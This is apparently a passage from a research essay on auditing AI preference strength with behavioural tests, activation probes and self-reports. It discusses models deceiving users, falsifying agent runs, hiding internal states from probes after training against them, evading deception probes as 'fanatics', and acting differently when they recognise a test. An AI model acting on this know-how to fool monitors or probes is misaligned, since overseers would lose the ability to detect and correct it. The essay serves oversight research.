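The training never included a report, so choosing according to a set of weights and describing those weights are clearly different abilities. The reports of the 4B and 8B models ended up negatively correlated with their choices, which nobody has explained. Accurate reports did not always develop later than good choices. In Gemma 4 31B, they either developed alongside good choices or did not develop. The 32B Qwen model also gave comparatively accurate reports throughout training when it could reason first, perhaps because it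 could try out some decisions before describing them.

Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from one layer after another to find where the instilled preferences were stored. The later version of the 32B model, which reported its preferences accurately, lost them when the adapter was removed from layers five or six places earlier than in the other version. The researchers suspect that a model can describe a preference only if the preference is available early enough for the layers that handle such descriptions to use it.

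In an experiment on the 14B model, the layers where it learned its preferences affected whether it could describe them. With adapters on all 40 layers, the model reported its preferences badly. With adapters on only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, it reported them much better, although these adapters had fewer trainable parameters. With adapters on only the later layers, its reports were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with its choices.

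The researchers then tested whether decisions and reports used the same parts of the adapter. For one new character at a time, they trained a small additional adapter on the early version of the 32B model and another on the late version. They kept 32 pairs of models in which both chose well but only the one built on the late version reported accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the new adapter contributed to decisions and, separately, to reports. The cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions averaged 0.34 in the models that reported accurately and 0.08 in those that did not.

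In the accurate reporters, decisions and reports both relied most on layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, reports still relied most on layer 38, but decisions relied most on layer 49. The researchers confirmed the difference by switching on only the parts of the adapter that mattered most for one task and testing the other. The accurate reporters needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts as the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

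This is the best evidence so far that some reports share a cause with the decisions they describe. It suggests that accurate reporters, at least on average, don't rely on a completely separate stored description of how they decide. But the two groups' similarity scores overlapped, so a low score could not identify an individual model as unreliable. An accurate reporter with a low score might be giving a correct account that has little to do with how it decides. Across 100 characters in the early 32B model, similarity was only weakly linked to accuracy (0.197).

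The method shows which parts of a network matter but not what values they encode. Atkinson and colleagues did not train a probe to predict the decision weights from the model's activations, and no other study seems to have done so with weights instilled this way. Researchers could train a probe to predict a character's true weight for an attribute from the activations as the model processes a choice, then test it on characters held out of the probe's training data. Because the experimenters set the weights, they could check whether the probe predicts each weight's size as well as its sign.

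Researchers could then shift the activations along the probe's direction until the probe reads Macbeth's ceiling weight as −30 instead of −90, and measure both his choices and the model's report. If the fitted weight and the reported weight both moved to about −30, the model would be using one graded quantity to decide and to describe its decision. If only the choices changed, the report would depend on something other than that quantity.

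## What an audit of preference strength could and could not show

Suppose a developer states that its model prioritizes honesty over helpfulness. An auditor wants to know whether it does, and how strongly, before the model misleads a user.

Behavioural tests alone are a slow way to detect rare failures. A model that misleads users in 1% of conversations has a 5% chance of passing 300 test conversations without a failure. In a service with a million such conversations a day, that model would mislead users in 10,000 of them. A measure of preference strength could help by distinguishing a model that passed easily from one that nearly failed.

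An auditor needs a checkable definition of how strongly a model prefers one option over another. Suppose a user asks for a job application that lists a certificate they don't have. The auditor can rewrite the request with rising stakes, from a slightly better salary to the loss of the user's home, and run each version many times. The model's margin is the number of steps from the original request to the first version on which it lies in at least half of its runs. An internal reading taken on the original request alone measures preference strength if it predicts this number.

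### The steps of an audit

The auditor first writes requests in which honesty makes a reply less helpful. Each request needs several wordings, because rewording alone changed the exchange rates between lives several-fold. The choice of cases also affects the vector used to measure preferences. Gilg and colleagues refitted their preference vector five times, leaving out a different collection of tasks each time. The utilities hardly changed (correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 with the originals), but leaving out the general instructions rotated the vector by about 45 degrees.

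Each reply then needs a label for which value it preserved. An AI judge can supply these labels and usually picks the same value under different instructions, but judges disagree about how strongly a text expresses a value. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for deception, takes labels from the model's own answers instead. It keeps a multiple-choice question only if the model gives the same answer ten times out of ten, then adds a hint that pushes the model towards another answer. If the model switches, the study counts the new answer as deceptive. This assumes that the hint changed the model's answer but not its belief, which may not always be true.

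Next, the auditor fits a probe and tests it on new conflicts against a baseline that uses only the text. Che and Wu could predict violations before the reply began. Their results on plain requests matter most here, since users rarely attach a priority rule to a question. On these requests, probes trained with explicit rules reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.79, while word counts scored 0.47 to 0.54. However, word counts are a weak baseline, and the method worked much less well when two protective values conflicted.

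The next check is steering. Che and Wu's directions shifted the balance between values, but Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that the direction that best separated the outcomes barely changed them. Under a checklist in *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of misaligned AI, an intervention should also change the target behaviour more than closely related behaviours. Gilg's vector might not pass this test, because it also overrides refusals and makes Gemma less likely to raise ethical concerns about long documents.

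The auditor then has to calibrate the reading by checking whether requests with higher readings withstand more steps of pressure. This step is the least developed part of the procedure. Berg and Kaiser's results suggest that a graded internal quantity can produce a graded preference, but Che and Wu have not calibrated their margins across pairs of values.

The whole audit needs repeating after each update. A probe trained on the ordinary Llama kept some of its accuracy on versions trained to have a particular character, but the same approach failed on a Qwen model trained to be a sadist. Separate products can share a model, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that these two Claude releases are the same underlying model with different safeguards. One set of activation readings could cover both, but each would need its own behavioural tests.

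### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose an alarm catches 80% of violations and also goes off for 10% of acceptable replies. If 1% of 10,000 replies are violations, it catches 80 of the 100 violations and wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 acceptable replies. Only about 7% of its alarms are real. The share depends heavily on how common violations are:

| Violation rate | Real alarms per 10,000 replies | False alarms per 10,000 replies | Share of alarms that are real |
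|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 500 | 89% |
| 10% | 800 | 900 | 47% |
| 1% | 80 | 990 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 999 | 0.8% |

Researchers often test probes under conditions like those in the first row. For example, Balp-Straffon and colleagues balanced their data so that the system and the user each won half the time. This is a sensible way to compare probes, but it gives little information about how many alarms would be real in ordinary use.

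The 80% figure is also optimistic. If the probe's scores for violations and non-violations follow bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of violations at a 10% false-positive rate requires an AUROC of 0.93. Che and Wu's best result before the reply was 0.88, at which a probe would catch about 65% of violations at the same false-positive rate.

Even a much higher AUROC doesn't solve the problem. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsification by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it allowed 1%. An agent may take many turns, and each one can trigger a false alarm. If errors are independent, a 2% rate produces at least one false alarm in a third of harmless 20-turn runs. If 1% of runs contained falsification, fewer than 2% of the flagged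 runs would contain any.

An alarm like the one in the table can still save work, because reviewing the 1,070 flagged replies out of 10,000 would find 80 of the 100 violations. Reviewing only replies that a second alarm with the same error rates also flagged would raise the share of real violations to 39%, if the two alarms' mistakes were unrelated. Two probes on the same activations would probably make related mistakes.

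An auditor may care less about individual replies than about the overall violation rate, which can be estimated from the number of alarms:

violation rate = (share of replies flagged − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10)

If the alarm flags 10.7% of replies, the estimated violation rate is 1%. But if the false-positive rate is actually 10.7% instead of 10%, a model with no violations would produce the same result. To detect a 1% violation rate this way, the auditor must know the false-positive rate to within a fraction of a percentage point.

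### Readings that change during a conversation

A reading's meaning can also change between the test and the conversation where it matters. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 27B to separate true answers from false ones. For each set of yes-or-no questions, they added up the probe's score for the true answer minus its score for the false one. A negative total means the probe scored the false answers higher overall.

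The total turned negative after a user told the model that it was "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers. A probe for ethical answers also reversed. The researchers then added opposite-day prompts to the factuality probe's training data, so that it would still track the truth on such prompts, and replayed two longer conversations. In one, a model discussed whether it was conscious, and in the other, it talked about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god.

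The improved probe still ranked true answers higher on general questions, but ranked false answers higher on questions about each conversation's topic. An auditor who checked the probe with standard science questions would conclude that it was working and miss this reversal.

The reversal seems to follow the role the model is playing. In a scripted debate about consciousness, the reading swung back and forth as the model switched sides. A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun had very little effect. The shifts were stronger in the 27-billion-parameter model than in the 12-billion one, and small in the 4-billion one, so tests on small models could miss the problem.

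Gemma's answers changed along with the readings, and its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to zero. Such a change in readings is a failure for a truth probe, but a preference probe's readings should change when the model's preference does, as Gilg's did under the evil persona. The auditor has to work out whether the model's priority has changed or whether the activations now encode the same priority differently.

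*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends scoring one fixed direction in every condition and reporting its scores beside those of probes refitted to each condition. If the fixed direction fails and the refitted probe succeeds, the information is still there in another form. But refitting requires labels from the new condition, and an auditor can't collect them for every conversation a user might start.

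Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation, so a reading that passes an intervention test on the first message may fail it on the twentieth. They studied only a few conversations, and they measured truth and ethics, not priorities between values. To test priorities directly, one could take the honesty reading at every turn, have the model answer the same request many times from that point, and check whether the reading still predicts how often the model lies.

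### A model that sincerely holds a bad priority

Probes for deception often rely on a conflict between what a model represents as true and what it asserts, which may leave a detectable mismatch in its activations. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) argues that these probes would miss a model with no such conflict. He trained one version of a model to be hostile to users on a harmless topic, and another to be hostile after reasoning that this would protect users. The two behaved almost identically. The probes flagged the first version more than 95% of the time but barely distinguished the second from an ordinary model.

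The contrast is less clear than it sounds, because one of the probes also flagged the ordinary model in 33% to 83% of cases, depending on which layers it used. Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can predict when a model will misbehave if the trigger is as complex as a cryptographic function. The proof assumes that a model's activations give a probe no more information than the input does. But a model uses information stored in its weights to detect a secret trigger, and the result of that detection must appear in its activations before it can affect the model's behaviour.

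An audit could measure preference strength even in a model with no inner conflict. A model that strongly prefers pleasing users to telling them the truth should have a large margin in favour of pleasing them, and a suitable probe could detect it. But the model might represent flattery as a kind of honesty. Its activations for a flattering lie could then resemble an ordinary model's activations for an honest reply, and a probe fitted to ordinary models would wrongly indicate a strong commitment to honesty.

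As a precaution, the auditor could compare probe readings on specific replies instead of relying on the name of a value. The auditor could place a flattering lie and an unwelcome truth in the conversation, as if the model had written them, and see which one scores higher on a general preference probe. If the lie scores higher, the model's concept of honesty differs from the auditor's. The auditor would still need to test the probe on models known to have bad priorities, and few of those may be available in a real audit.

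### Training against the reading

A developer that can use a probe to measure how firmly a model favours honesty may want to train the model to score higher. That training could make the model favour honesty more, or it could change only the activations that the probe reads. Haralambiev cites a 2025 study by Gupta and Jenner in which training against probes taught models to hide their internal states from the probes.

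Gilg's results suggest that a model could hide a priority from a probe with little change in its behavior. Gemma made nearly the same choices without the preference vector, so training could probably alter what the probe reads without much effect on what the model does. The probe would then stop flagging a priority that the model still had.

A developer can cause a milder version of this problem without training on the probe. Suppose it trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the highest honesty reading. If true honesty and measurement error vary equally among the versions, the released version's reading will be about 2.6 units above average, where one unit is the standard deviation of true honesty. Only half of that lead will reflect true honesty, because choosing the highest reading also favors versions whose measurement error happens to raise it.

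To guard against both problems, the auditor can fit a second probe to different conflicts or at a different layer, keep it secret, and never let the developer use it to train or select models. If the reading from the developer's probe improves and the reading from the secret probe doesn't, the developer's probe has probably stopped measuring the priority. If both readings improve, the auditor still has to check whether the model withstands more pressure, since training could have changed the activations that both probes read.

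### Access and current practice

A customer who uses a model over the internet receives text, not activations. An outside auditor who wants to read activations needs the model's weights or a developer willing to run the probe. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes an outside assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research. Anthropic provided 10 business days of API access with the model's reasoning visible, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. An audit of preference strength would also need activations.

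*AgentDecept* replayed Gemini's transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, and read GLM's activations. This method can detect falsification that is visible in a transcript. But it measures how GLM represents Gemini's text, so it can't show how close Gemini came to choosing differently.

Developers take internal readings of their own models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published with the model in April 2026, includes emotion probes and tests for signs that the model knew it was being evaluated without saying so. According to *Section 5*, an outside summary of the card's welfare assessment, Anthropic also used the emotion probes while testing which tasks the model preferred, and the model's stated preferences correlated with its internal emotion representations. This comes closest to an internal measure of preference, but a correlation with emotion does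 not show how much pressure would reverse a choice.

By November, Anthropic was also grading how internal states affect a model's actions. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method used for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the tools' readings connect a state, such as believing that the situation is a test, to a specific choice. For evaluation awareness, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

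The ten-point scale grades the evidence for a connection, not how much the state influenced the choice. cheema similarly criticises the card for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of evaluation awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. An auditor of preference strength would need that kind of estimate.

OpenAI's published measures for GPT-6 Astra concern behaviour. OpenAI's safety overview reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card adds that OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use outside the company for misalignment, and that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Some of the drop in flags could therefore reflect misbehaviour that the monitors missed. The count also leaves out cases where the model nearly misbehaved.

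AI companies and the White House agreed on outside audits in late 2026. Those audits could measure preference strength only if their terms let auditors read a model's activations or have the developer run probes for them.

### What each instrument can miss

An auditor has three main instruments, and each has different blind spots:

| Instrument | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
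| Behavioural tests | How often the model keeps the priority in the cases tried | Rare failures, narrow passes, and a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test |
| Activation readings | An internal quantity that predicted the outcome in earlier cases | A priority that the model encodes differently in a new role, later in a conversation or after training |
| Self-reports | The weights that the model says it uses | Weights that it can't report, and descriptions that no longer match its decisions |

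Self-reports are the easiest evidence to collect but the hardest to trust alone, since GPT-4o's were imperfect even after it was trained on accurate reports. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 says that the model repeatedly asked the company to check its self-reports against evidence of its internal states.

The three instruments are most useful together when their results disagree. Suppose a model is honest in all 300 test conversations and its self-reports rank honesty first, but its internal readings on 12 of the requests are close to those on requests where it has lied before. The auditor should increase the pressure on those 12 first. If the model lies after one increase, the readings revealed a weakness that the other two instruments did not. If it stays honest through ten increases, the readings understated how strongly it prefers honesty, and the auditor should recalibrate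 them before relying on them elsewhere.
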